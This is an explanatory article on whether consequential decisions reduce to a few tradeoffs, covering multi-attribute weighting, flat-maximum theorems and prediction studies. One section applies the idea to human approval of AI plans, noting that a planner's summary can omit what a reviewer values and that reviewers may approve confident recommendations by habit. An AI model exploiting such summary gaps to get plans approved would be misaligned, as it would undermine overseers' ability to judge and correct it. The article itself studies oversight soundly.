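# Whether consequential decisions come down to a few understandable tradeoffs

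## The claim and why human review of AI plans depends on it

Decision analysis is the study of how to choose between options that differ in several ways and have uncertain results. An old idea in the field is that even large decisions, once someone has worked through the detail, come down to a few tradeoffs that an ordinary person can understand. Some AI safety proposals for keeping capable systems under human direction now depend on this idea. In these proposals, the system works out a plan, summarises it and waits for a person to approve it. A summary has room for only a few considerations, so this works only if a few are enough to judge the plan.

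### An airport, forty facts and three numbers

Suppose a ministry has to choose among four sites for a new airport, and its engineers have recorded forty facts about each, including soil, fog, bird counts, the number of farms to buy and the distance to the nearest railway. Most of these facts don't help with the choice. Every site has room for two runways and can meet the same safety standard, and fog differs by only a day or two a year. Other facts matter only because they affect something else, as soft soil and a long rail spur both raise the cost. After the engineers sort this out, three differences remain that people would argue about.

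| Site | Cost to build (£ billion) | People living under loud noise | Average journey to the city (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marsh | 9 | 5,000 | 70 |
| Ridge | 7 | 20,000 | 50 |
| Vale | 8 | 30,000 | 55 |
| Heath | 6 | 60,000 | 35 |

Each column of numbers describes an attribute, a difference between the options that matters to the person choosing. Almost everyone cares more about safety than about journey times, but safety does not affect this choice because the sites are equally safe.

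The ministry can drop Vale without any argument about values, because Ridge is cheaper, quieter and closer to the city. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, so Ridge dominates Vale. Marsh, Ridge and Heath form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates. Switching between them always involves a tradeoff, meaning a gain on one attribute and a loss on another. Compared with Ridge, Heath would save a billion pounds and fifteen minutes a journey but expose 40,000 more people to loud noise.

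To settle on one site, the ministry has to decide how much each attribute counts. A common device for this is a weighted sum. Galves, Watanabe and colleagues (2010), in *Structuring and Evaluation of the Railroad Connection*, applied one to a rail link between São Paulo and Viracopos airport:

V(A) = w₁v₁(A) + w₂v₂(A) + … + wₙvₙ(A)

Here v₁(A) is the score of option A on attribute 1, and w₁ is the weight of that attribute, the number that says how much it counts in the total. Let the worst of the four sites on each attribute score 0 and the best score 1, with the others in proportion. With weights of 0.3 for cost, 0.4 for noise and 0.3 for journey time, Ridge scores 0.66, Heath 0.60, Vale 0.45 and Marsh 0.40. (The 0.4 is the worth of going from 60,000 people under the noise to 5,000. It does not measure how much the ministry cares about quiet in general. The sum also assumes that the worth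 of a quieter site does not depend on its price or its distance, which is not always true.)

We can vary the weight on noise and split the rest evenly between cost and journey time. Heath comes first when the weight on noise is below about 0.34, Ridge from there to about 0.69, and Marsh above that. Vale never comes first. A minister who has read none of the forty facts can therefore make this choice sensibly by deciding how much quiet matters relative to cost and journey time.

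Real cases use longer lists, though not always much longer. Ralph Keeney's *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, prepared for Mexico's Ministry of Public Works, compared strategies for Mexico City's airports on six attributes: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access time. Someone also has to choose which sites to compare, including the four in the invented example. The Roskill Commission, which looked for a site for a third London airport between 1968 and 1970, started with 78 sites, cut them to 29 and then examined four in detail. Those four were its option set, the alternatives it actually compared out of all those it could have considered. Whoever draws up the option set settles a good deal before anyone weighs noise against money.

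### Three different claims

The invented airport illustrates one version of the idea, in which only a few attributes of the outcome separate the leading options. Someone who says a decision "came down to two or three things" may instead mean that only a few uncertain inputs determine which option is best, or that only a few reasons explain why the plan works.

An uncertain input is a fact or quantity that the forecasts depend on and that nobody knows yet. Britain's Airports Commission considered both attributes and uncertain inputs when it compared three schemes for a new runway in south-east England. According to the UK government's *Further review and sensitivities report airport capacity in the south east*, the commission weighed passenger benefits, wider economic effects and tax revenue against the noise, air pollution and cost of each scheme, all of which are attributes. The Airports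 Commission's *Business case and sustainability assessment* also set out several scenarios for air travel, including faster global growth, a relative decline of Europe and a stronger position for low-cost airlines. Which scenario will happen is an uncertain input. People don't choose an airport for the sake of a scenario, but the scenario affects how many people fly and therefore how large the benefits and the noise will be.

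Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. In the table of four sites, three attributes separate the options. But the figure of 20,000 people for Ridge might depend on fifty assumptions about flight paths, aircraft types, wind and housebuilding. Errors in a few of them would not change the ranking, though many small errors in the same direction would. Ridge might also cost £7 billion only because the builders have found two hundred small savings in the drainage, the land purchases and the order of the works. The decision would then involve few attributes but many uncertain inputs and many reasons.

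Suppose instead that the two leading sites differ on twenty attributes of similar weight, such as farmland, jobs, old churches, bird life and freight, and that most of these differences depend on whether the city's existing airport will close. If it closes, the inland site is better overall, and if it stays open, the coastal site is. One uncertain input therefore decides which site is better, but the minister still has twenty attributes to weigh, and either plan may need hundreds of details to go right.

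A similar issue came up in the House of Lords debate on the Roskill report (Hansard, 1971). One speaker disputed the common belief that building an airport on the coast at Foulness would minimize noise. The speaker argued that Luton Airport would shut if the government built at Cublington, an inland site, but would keep growing if it built at Foulness, and that the noise around Luton might then equal or exceed the noise of an airport at Cublington. So the noise comparison depended heavily on what would happen at Luton, which was not one of the options.

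For the claim about reasons, suppose one site is a disused air force base. The state owns the land and a long runway is already there, so an airport could open within five years. Anyone can follow that explanation. But whether the base is a better choice than the other sites may still depend on twenty attributes and dozens of guesses about demand, fuel prices and housing.

### Franklin's method

Benjamin Franklin gave an early and famous statement of the idea in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to take a post with Lord Shelburne. Franklin declined to recommend an answer and instead described a procedure he called "moral or prudential algebra". He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and over three or four days noted the considerations on each side as they occurred to him. Then he estimated their weights. Where one consideration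 on each side seemed equal, he struck out both. Where one reason in favour seemed equal to two against, he struck out all three. He continued until he could see where the balance lay, and if another day or two of thought added nothing important, he decided accordingly.

Franklin's procedure turns a long list of reasons into a short one, which is why it appeals to people who think decisions are basically simple. But the reasons left at the end depend on which ones he strikes out together. Suppose there are three reasons in favour, with weights 3, 2 and 1, and two against, with weights 3 and 2. Franklin could strike out the two 3s and then the two 2s, which leaves only the smallest reason in favour. He could also strike out the 3 against with the 2 and the 1 in favour, which leaves the largest reason in favour and the smaller one against. The balance is one point in favour either way, but a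 friend who saw only the remaining reasons would get a quite different account of why Franklin decided as he did, depending on which way he had done it.

The reasons Franklin crossed out may also be the most important ones on the page. He crossed them out because he judged them equal in weight, and if he misjudged one, the answer could change. This is a small problem when he is weighing his own reasons, since he knows what he crossed out and can go back to it. It is a larger problem when staff or a machine crosses out the reasons and the person who must decide sees only what remains.

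### Previews and checks for AI systems

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "genie" for an AI system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. He considered a "genie-with-a-preview", which would first show the user a prediction of the main aspects of the command's likely outcome and proceed only once the user confirmed. He noted that a "sovereign", a system that acts on its own under an open-ended mandate, could have the same preview. He thought it prudent on balance to use a preview where one was available, and suggested giving the reviewer a simple veto, usable only a few times, instead of control over every detail. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* treats the genie as a possible design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. A commenter on that article sketches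 a version that describes its plans and their probable consequences for people to check, carries them out, and then takes further requests.

In *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that doing what a particular person means by what they say ("do what I mean", or DWIM) is a coherent main goal for an AI. The fuller version of the goal is "do what I mean and check". Herd compares it to a good employee who, told to set up a European division, takes the possible plans to the boss before committing to any of them, because each would open some opportunities and close others. Herd has also remarked that it would be "pretty trivial overhead" for an AGI to summarise its plan briefly and ask for approval, particularly when the plan would have large effects. Herd's later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*,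 is more cautious about the approach, though it still treats instruction-following as the most likely main goal for the first AGIs. Herd writes there that having the system predict the results of major requests before acting would not be foolproof, but would be useful in proportion to how well the system can predict.

Some commercial products already include simple versions of plan review. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, offers a mode in which its AI agent makes no edits until the user approves a written plan. The plan usually contains a goal, the steps, a preview of the changes, and any risks or points for the user to confirm.

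Herd's remark about overhead is surely right about the writing, since an AI system can produce a one-page summary with almost no effort. But while a minister can read three numbers in a minute, finding out whether they are the right three could take as long as studying all forty facts. The work also grows with the number of decisions. One commenter in the Arbital discussion objects that a system needing human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical, especially if people had to consult other AI systems that needed human decisions of their own. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, warn that approval requests can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. People may then grow used to them and approve whatever the agent confidently recommends. Human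 review stays both quick and effective only if the reader needs to know little.

### What a reviewer has to learn from a summary

The planner is the person or system that searches for and proposes a plan, and the reviewer is the person who must approve or reject it. The reviewer's approval is meaningful if they would have rejected a plan that full knowledge would lead them to reject. By this test, a summary is good enough when it leads the reviewer to the same verdict they would reach after reading and understanding everything.

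A short text can be enough for the minister to review the airport plan, but it would have to include the rival sites, because a minister who reads only "Ridge, £7 billion, 50 minutes" can't know that Heath is cheaper and Marsh quieter. It would also have to include whatever the minister cares about, even if the planner gave it no weight. If there is a burial ground under the second runway at Ridge, and the minister would have refused the site because of it, an approval given without knowing about it is worth very little. The minister also needs to know which open questions could reverse the ranking, and needs some reason to believe the forecasts. Understanding why the plan works would provide a reason, and a long record of accurate forecasts by the same planner might too.

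If the options differ in only a few attributes but the plan works for hundreds of reasons, the minister can choose well between the predicted results but has to take the predictions on trust. If the options differ in many attributes, three numbers are too few to show the minister which site they would prefer, even if they trust the forecasts.

Someone also has to know which facts belong in the summary. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, that the future is too large to describe in a short conversation, so the AI would have to leave out nearly everything and direct the reviewer's attention to the details that might make the outcome worthless. That works when the AI knows that a feature might bother the reviewer but is unsure whether it would. An AI that is wrong about what the reviewer values, and does not know where it is wrong,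 has no reason to mention the burial ground. This problem arises even with an honest planner, and a planner much stronger than its reviewer may create others.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Mathematics can partly test the claim about attributes by showing when a change of weights leaves the best option unchanged. Published analyses of real choices can show how many attributes separated the options, but only among the options the analysts had already chosen to compare. Prediction studies provide indirect evidence. They examine cues, which are observable features used to predict something unobserved, as when a college uses a test score to predict later grades. These studies can measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by weighting the cues crudely or ignoring most of them, but they cannot establish what anyone ought to value.

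Analysts can test the claim about inputs directly with sensitivity analyses, in which they change a model's uncertain inputs and measure how much the result changes. This works only if the model includes the inputs that matter. The claim about reasons is hardest to defend for strategies that succeed through many small advantages. People can also test it on results that AI systems have already found, by trying to work out why each result is true or works.

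Evidence about reviewers comes from experiments on attention, which measure how many attributes people take in when they choose. Government records show what leaders had in front of them when they decided. Often it was an options memo, a short document that sets out a few courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from option sets that people drew up, such as the Roskill Commission's four sites. The arguments about much stronger planners concern whether it carries over to plans that no human staff would have thought to list.

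## Mathematical results on when attribute weights matter

In the airport example, the minister could make a sensible choice by deciding how much quiet matters relative to cost and journey time. Mathematics can partly answer how accurate that judgment has to be. For many problems, a wide range of weights gives nearly the same result as the best weights, which researchers call the flat maximum. Where it holds, a reviewer needs to know which attributes matter but needs only a fairly rough estimate of how much each one matters. Most of the proofs concern prediction, though, and in 1978 the psychologist Gary McClelland argued that they do not apply to the choices people find hard.

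### Why crude weights often work

Suppose many options differ on two attributes, x₁ and x₂. Standardize both, so that on each attribute the average option scores 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Let r be the correlation between the attributes. It is 1 if options that do well on one always do equally well on the other, 0 if the two have no linear relation, and −1 if every gain on one comes with an equal loss on the other. A person whose true weights are w and 1 − w would score each option as

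T = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂

Someone with no idea of the weights might simply take the average, E = ½x₁ + ½x₂.

The covariance of T and E works out at (1 + r)/2, whatever w is, and the variance of E is also (1 + r)/2. The variance of T is w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r, which simplifies to 1 − 2(1 − r)w(1 − w). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the scores:

corr(T, E) = √((1 + r)/2) / √(1 − 2(1 − r)w(1 − w))

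If two attributes are uncorrelated (r = 0) and one should have three times the weight of the other (w = 0.75), the correlation between equally weighted and correctly weighted scores is about 0.89. It falls to 0.83 if the ratio is five to one, and to 0.71 if the second attribute should have no weight. A positive correlation between the attributes raises these figures, to 0.96 in the three-to-one case when r = 0.5. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) sets out the formula for these correlations before explaining why it is a poor guide to decisions.

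The statistician Samuel Wilks had proved a more general result in 1938, while working on mental tests. As Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, summarises it, the average correlation between two weighted sums of the same k attributes falls short of 1 by an amount of the order of 1/k, and the gap closes faster when the attributes are more strongly correlated. Newman also uses a formula from test theory that helps to explain this:

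R² = A / (A + c²(1 − r)), where A = 1 + (k − 1)r

Here R is the correlation between an equal-weight score and a score with unequal weights, r is the average correlation between pairs of attributes, and c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. When r is positive, A keeps growing as attributes are added, so R² approaches 1 unless the weights become much more unequal. With ten attributes weighted 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, R² is 0.79 if the attributes are uncorrelated and 0.95 if their average correlation is 0.3. With fifty attributes weighted from 50 down to 1 and the same average correlation of 0.3, R² is almost 0.99.

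In 1975 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth derived the lowest value that R can take and suggested that equal weights would do for most prediction problems. Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) gave an "equal weights theorem" for k uncorrelated cues whose true regression coefficients, the weights that predict best, are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The forecaster replaces all of them with 0.5. If one coefficient is wrong by d, the forecast explains d² less of the variance in the outcome, so an error of 0.1 loses only 1% of the variance. The maximum is flat because squaring a small error makes it much smaller.

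Wainer put the expected loss at k/96, but the average of d² over that range is 1/48, so the figure should be k/48, or about 4% of the variance for two cues. Stillwell and Edwards (1979) mention in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* that Laughlin had pointed out errors in Wainer's estimate in 1978, but they still thought the conclusion tenable. Studies of real predictions also support it, including those in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Hogarth and Karelaia later derived the conditions under which a single cue, equal weights or regression can be expected to predict best.

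Wainer's result requires that higher values of each cue go with higher values of the outcome, and that the cues be positively correlated with one another. Forecasters can often meet both conditions. For example, students with good test scores tend to have good grades as well. The same is true in much of personnel selection, where *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies Wilks's theorem to argue that weights usually make little difference to how candidates rank.

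### Why hard choices are different

An admissions committee doesn't need weights to choose between an applicant with high test scores and high grades and one with neither. According to McClelland, the committee argues about applicants with high scores and low grades, or the reverse. Among those applicants, scores and grades are negatively correlated, even though they are positively correlated among all applicants.

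McClelland gives two reasons to expect this in almost any hard choice. First, people often have to give up one good thing to get another, as commuters do when the faster way to work costs more. Second, once the decision-maker has dropped every dominated option, any remaining option that is better on one of two attributes must be worse on the other, so the ranking on cost, for example, is the exact reverse of the ranking on quality.

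Stillwell and Edwards illustrate this with eight imaginary cars, to which they gave random scores on four attributes. Every pair of attributes was positively correlated. Removing the four dominated cars changed the correlation between the second and third attributes from 0.06 to −0.89. A buyer whose true weights were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 but who used equal weights would choose the wrong car and lose 17% of the value of the best one. The remaining cars' overall scores under the true and equal weights still had a correlation of 0.90, so even a high correlation does not guarantee the same first choice.

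To find out how negative the correlations are likely to be, McClelland used a family of artificial Pareto frontiers:

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

Here each attribute runs from 0 to 1 instead of being standardized. When a = 1, the frontier is a straight line, and every gain on one attribute means an equal loss on the other. When a = 2, it is a quarter circle. When a = 8, it is nearly a square corner, and one option scores 0.92 on both attributes, so there is hardly any tradeoff left. McClelland thought most practical problems would fall between the straight line and the square corner. The correlation between the attributes is −1 on the line, about −0.93 on the quarter circle and −0.73 even at a = 8.

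With r = −0.93 and w = 0.75, the first formula gives a correlation of about 0.35 between true and equal-weight scores, down from 0.89, so equal weights account for only about 12% of the variance in the true scores. On the quarter circle, if a person's larger weight is above 0.58, ignoring the other attribute matches their true scores better than weighting the two equally.

The same thing happens with more attributes. If all the correlations between k attributes are equal, they cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1). At that limit, A in Newman's formula is 0 and every option has the same total score, so the totals can't distinguish between them. In McClelland's simulations, the average correlation on the frontier was close to this limit whether the tradeoffs were severe or weak. With eight attributes and weak tradeoffs, equal weights could account for as little as 3% of the variance.

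Stillwell and Edwards describe a 1973 simulation in which David Seaver scored 1,000 options on five attributes with true weights in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Equal weights gave scores that correlated 0.75 with the true ones across all the options, but 0.51 among 100 undominated options. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which have the right order but are much too even, gave correlations of 0.97 across all the options and 0.96 among the undominated ones. When Seaver reversed those weights, the correlations were 0.34 and −0.16.

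### How much value the wrong weights lose

A correlation measures agreement over the whole list of options, but a person making a choice only needs the best one. McClelland therefore proposed dividing the value of the option that the wrong weights select by the value of the best option available, using the true weights to calculate both values.

On the quarter circle, the best option always has scores in the same proportion as the weights. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), which is worth 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.79. Someone who uses equal weights would choose (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71, or about 90% of the best. Someone who swaps the two weights would choose (0.32, 0.95), which is worth 0.47, or 40% less than the best.

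So equal weights can rank the options very badly and still lead to a fairly good choice. On this frontier, the share of value a person obtains is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights they used, which falls slowly at first as the angle grows. For uncorrelated attributes, the correlation formula is this same cosine, which is why both calculations give 0.89. The maximum is still flat for moderate errors in the weights, though not for large ones.

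The 90% figure somewhat overstates how well equal weights do, because its baseline is a hypothetical option with the lowest score on both attributes. The worst option on the frontier is (0, 1), which is worth 0.25. Relative to that option, equal weights obtain about 85% of the possible gain and reversed weights about 41%.

The loss also depends on how steep the tradeoff is. The figures below apply McClelland's theorem to a person with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

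| Frontier | Loss with equal weights | Loss if the person considers only the more important attribute | Loss with reversed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 1.1 (severe tradeoff) | 29% | under 1% | 67% |
| a = 2 (moderate) | 11% | 5% | 40% |
| a = 8 (weak) | 2% | 20% | 8% |

When tradeoffs are severe, a compromise gives up a lot on both attributes, so the best option is close to one end of the frontier and the person needs to know little more than which end. When tradeoffs are weak, one option is good on both attributes. A person who weights the attributes equally will find it, but a person who looks at only one attribute will miss it. When tradeoffs are moderate, neither method is reliable. McClelland thought moderate tradeoffs were probably the most common in practice and that accurate weights were most useful for them.

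Even then the weights don't need to be very accurate if their order is right. On the quarter circle, if an attribute's true weight is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 gives at least 95% of the best value. Someone who knows only which attribute matters more could use weights of two thirds and one third, which always give at least 89% of the best value there, whereas equal weights can give as little as 71%. This is encouraging for human review, because a minister who can't say whether quiet deserves 0.4 or 0.5 may still know that it matters more than journey time.

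McClelland thought 95% would usually satisfy people, but that a 5% loss might be unacceptable where a decision involved great expense or many people's health and safety. If the scores were very unreliable, even a 20% loss from poor weights might hardly matter.

### How many attributes a person can ignore

For a reviewer with a one-page summary, it matters more how many attributes the page can leave out. An example with an assumed frontier shows what this depends on. Suppose there are n attributes and the undominated options lie on part of the sphere x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = 1, which extends the quarter circle to more dimensions. Let |w| be the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). The best option again has scores proportional to the weights, and its value is |w|.

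If someone uses only the m largest weights, wₘ, and treats the rest as zero, they choose the option whose scores are proportional to those weights and zero on every other attribute. Its true value is |wₘ|, the Euclidean length of wₘ, so they obtain |wₘ|/|w| of the best value.

If each weight is half the one before it (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the attribute with the largest weight gives 87% of the best value by itself, the top two give 97% and the top three give 99%, so a summary of three attributes would be enough for almost any purpose, however long the full list. If a hundred attributes all have the same weight, five of them give √(5/100), or about 22%, of the best value, and it takes 81 to reach 90%.

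Real weights presumably lie between these extremes. If a hundred weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/100, the top five give 95% of the best value, although they make up only 44% of the total weight. If the weights fall off more slowly, as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, the top five give 66%. Whether a choice comes down to a few attributes therefore depends on how concentrated the weights are. Knowing only that the list is long, or that some attributes matter more than others, is not enough to tell.

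The shape of the frontier also matters. For five of a hundred equal weights, the 22% rises to 76% under a severe tradeoff (a = 1.1), where an option that excels at a few things is nearly as good as any other. The figure falls to 7% under a weak tradeoff (a = 8), where some option does fairly well on everything but a person who looks at only five attributes has no reason to pick it. The results for halving weights depend much less on the shape, and three of those weights still give 92% when a = 8.

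The ninety-five neglected attributes all score 0 because an unrestricted search of the sphere would produce that result if it maximized only the other five. In a short list of ordinary options, the one that does best on five attributes would usually be about average on the others. If the attributes are independent and normally distributed, a person who chooses from such a list by five of them can also expect 22% of the improvement over a random pick that they would get by considering all hundred.

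### How many options dominance removes

Dropping dominated options, as the ministry did with Vale, is the easiest simplification for a reviewer to trust, but it becomes much less useful as the number of attributes grows.

Take 1,000 options with random scores on two independent attributes, and sort them from best to worst on the first. The option in place i is undominated only if it has the best score on the second attribute among the first i options, and the chance of that is 1/i. The expected number of undominated options is therefore

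1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5

When options are ranked on one of three attributes, the option in place i is undominated only if no option above it beats it on both of the other two. The expected number of undominated options among i options with two attributes is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, so the chance that the option in place i is one of them is that sum divided by i. Adding these chances over all 1,000 places gives about 29 undominated options. Repeating the calculation for each added attribute gives 76 for four attributes, 157 for five and about 765 for ten.

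Two independent attributes therefore leave a list of options that would fit on one page, while ten leave more than three quarters of the options. With ten, the decision-maker has to rely on weights to choose among those that remain. Positively correlated attributes leave fewer options, because an option that is good in one respect tends to be good in others. The number of attributes also matters less when they are positively correlated, because several of them measure much the same thing.

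Weighted sums can shorten the list further, because some undominated options don't come first under any weights. Of the eighty bullets that the Denver police considered, only three could come first. Someone who knows the order of the weights but not their size can also use cumulative dominance, a stronger test that compares running totals of the scores, starting with the most important attribute.

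### From assumed frontiers to actual option sets

McClelland's theorems assume infinitely many options along a smooth curve, that their scores are known exactly, and that a weighted sum captures what the person wants. In practice, people usually choose among a few unevenly spaced options. A change in the weights may then not affect the choice until it passes a threshold, when the choice switches to another option.

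In the airport example, equal weights put 0.33 on noise, just below the weight at which Ridge overtakes Heath, so Heath wins by 0.67 to 0.66. A minister whose true weight on noise is 0.35, with the rest split evenly, loses about 1% by mistakenly choosing Heath, because the two sites are nearly tied. The loss rises to 9% at a true weight of 0.4 and to 42% at 0.6.

McClelland recommends doing this calculation for each decision instead of relying on the general curves. The analyst lists the undominated options and a range of weights that the decision-maker might plausibly hold. For every pair of weightings in that range, the analyst treats one as true and the other as a mistaken estimate, then calculates how much value is lost by choosing the option that the estimate selects. If the loss is small for every pair, the weights can be rough. Otherwise, the analyst knows which distinction to ask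 the decision-maker about. Newman had already shown with a set of real cars that different weights could lead to different choices.

A theorem can establish that three attributes are enough if each weight is half the previous one, but only evidence about a particular person or ministry can show that their weights fall that fast. The calculation also cannot detect an attribute that nobody listed, such as the burial ground at Ridge, because that attribute has zero weight in both the assumed true weights and the estimate.

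## Prediction studies that compare crude weights with optimal ones

The effect of crude weights is easier to measure in forecasts than in a decision like the ministry's choice of airport site, because nobody can check afterwards which site was best. A university that predicts how its students will do can compare the predictions with the results a few years later and work out how much the predictions would have improved with better weights. Psychologists have tested forecasts this way for decades. They often find that an improper linear model, which is a weighted sum with equal, intuitive or random weights instead of statistically optimal ones, predicts about as well as an optimal model and better than an expert.

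### Dawes's five comparisons

The best-known evidence is a table of five studies that Dawes took from a 1974 paper he wrote with Corrigan. In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists read 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. The correct answer was taken to be a later diagnosis based on fuller information.

The second and third studies concerned 90 first-year graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois. Eighty other Illinois students predicted the first-year students' grades from ten cues, such as aptitude tests, college grades and peer ratings, and 41 students at the University of Oregon did the same. The fourth study compared the Oregon psychology department's admissions ratings with faculty ratings of the same students a few years later. In the fifth, people in a laboratory used the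 size, shape and greyness of ellipses to estimate their "value", which the experimenters had set by a formula.

The figures below are validities, the correlations between predictions and outcomes.

| Prediction task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
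| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none given |

Regression finds the weights that best fit a set of cases with known outcomes. Those weights tend to predict those cases better than new ones, so the last column shows how well they predict other cases. A model of a judge is a regression fitted to the judge's predictions instead of the outcomes. It estimates the weights the judge seems to use and applies them the same way to every case, unaffected by fatigue.

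At first Dawes thought the models predicted better than the judges because of this consistency. He assumed that judges follow sound principles but also suffer from boredom and headaches, and that the model keeps only the principles. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes how he came to doubt this explanation, about which he wrote, "I was wrong." He had a research assistant try random weights. For each cue, the assistant drew a number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, dropped any minus sign, and used the result as the weight. The only knowledge in the model was the direction of each cue, for example that higher test scores go with higher grades. Over 10,000 such models for each task, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better.

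Random or equal weights make sense only after the cues are standardized. Dawes gives the example of one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would put the first far ahead, because test scores run into the hundreds and grade averages stop at 4. If the standard deviation is, say, 70 points for the test and 0.25 for grades, the first applicant is 1 standard deviation ahead on the test and 1.6 behind on grades, so the second ranks higher under equal weights.

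### How much the table can support

Equal weights beat regression in three rows, but two of those rows use the same 90 students. With ten cues, the regression had only nine students per weight, and Dawes says it takes 15 or 20 for regression weights to do better than equal ones on new cases. The psychiatric study had the most data for estimating weights, with 78 patients per score. There regression explained about 21% of the variance (0.46 squared) and equal weights about 12%, so using equal weights lost nearly half of the variance that regression explained.

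People tend to remember the admissions study because an equally weighted average of three numbers predicted students' later results much better (a correlation of 0.48) than a committee of professors did (0.19). The three numbers were a test score, undergraduate grades and a rating of how selective the applicant's college was. The committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, so Dawes could compare its judgments with later results for only 23 of the 111 students. With 23 cases, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the correlations for both the regression and the equal weights.

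The study also covers only students the committee had admitted. Dawes acknowledges that this narrows the range of the cues and tends to make them negatively correlated, since an applicant with poor grades usually gets in by being strong elsewhere. The restriction probably lowers the committee's figure most, because admission depended partly on the committee's own ratings.

The case against unaided judgment is better than this one study, though. Lewis Goldberg, who ran the psychiatric study, found that only five of the 29 clinicians beat equal weights and none beat regression. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out, from 60 firms, the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, against 72% for the models of the officers, and Libby concluded that here the experts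 were better than their models. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72% of the models came out ahead of the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities was right about 80% of the firms by itself. (That figure may flatter the ratio if someone singled it out after seeing how all five had done.)

### Choosing the cues and combining them

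Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they see. His clearest example is a study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival. No formula could have picked out those features under the microscope as the doctors did, but the doctors lost the information when they combined the features into a single rating.

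Adding up cues can work well even when the true formula isn't a sum, as long as more of each cue always shifts the outcome in the same direction. In the ellipse experiment, the true formula multiplied the three dimensions in pairs and added the products, yet a plain sum tracked it almost perfectly. A sum would do badly if more of a cue were good in some cases and bad in others, as when rain helps a farmer before a flood but hurts him after one.

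In their 1974 paper, Dawes and Corrigan reduced good prediction to choosing the right variables and knowing "how to add". A minister who has to approve an airport plan might do well by giving roughly equal weight to five facts about it, provided they are the right five and the minister is told which direction is good for each. Choosing the facts is harder because it takes expertise. Even the random models in Dawes's table used variables that knowledgeable people had chosen, and whose direction they knew. If the planner chooses the five facts, the minister is relying on the planner's expertise.

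### Predicting the course of people's lives

Dawes's studies used between three and eleven cues. A later project, the Fragile Families Challenge, tested whether thousands would help. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data from a survey that had followed American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades and whether the family had suffered eviction or material hardship.

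The organizers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark was only slightly worse than the best entry and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The entries' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

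Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes instead of six, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. They also ran a regression on the single best cue for each outcome. The winning model's median gain over that regression was 0.01, and the single cue did better for 31% of the outcomes. The models could have been more elaborate, because each could use at most 50 of more than 15,000 available cues, and the researchers used standard methods that they did not adapt to each outcome.

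Richer data have helped somewhat. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a challenge in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering about six million people. The score was F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and has a maximum of 1.

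| Method | Survey | Registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
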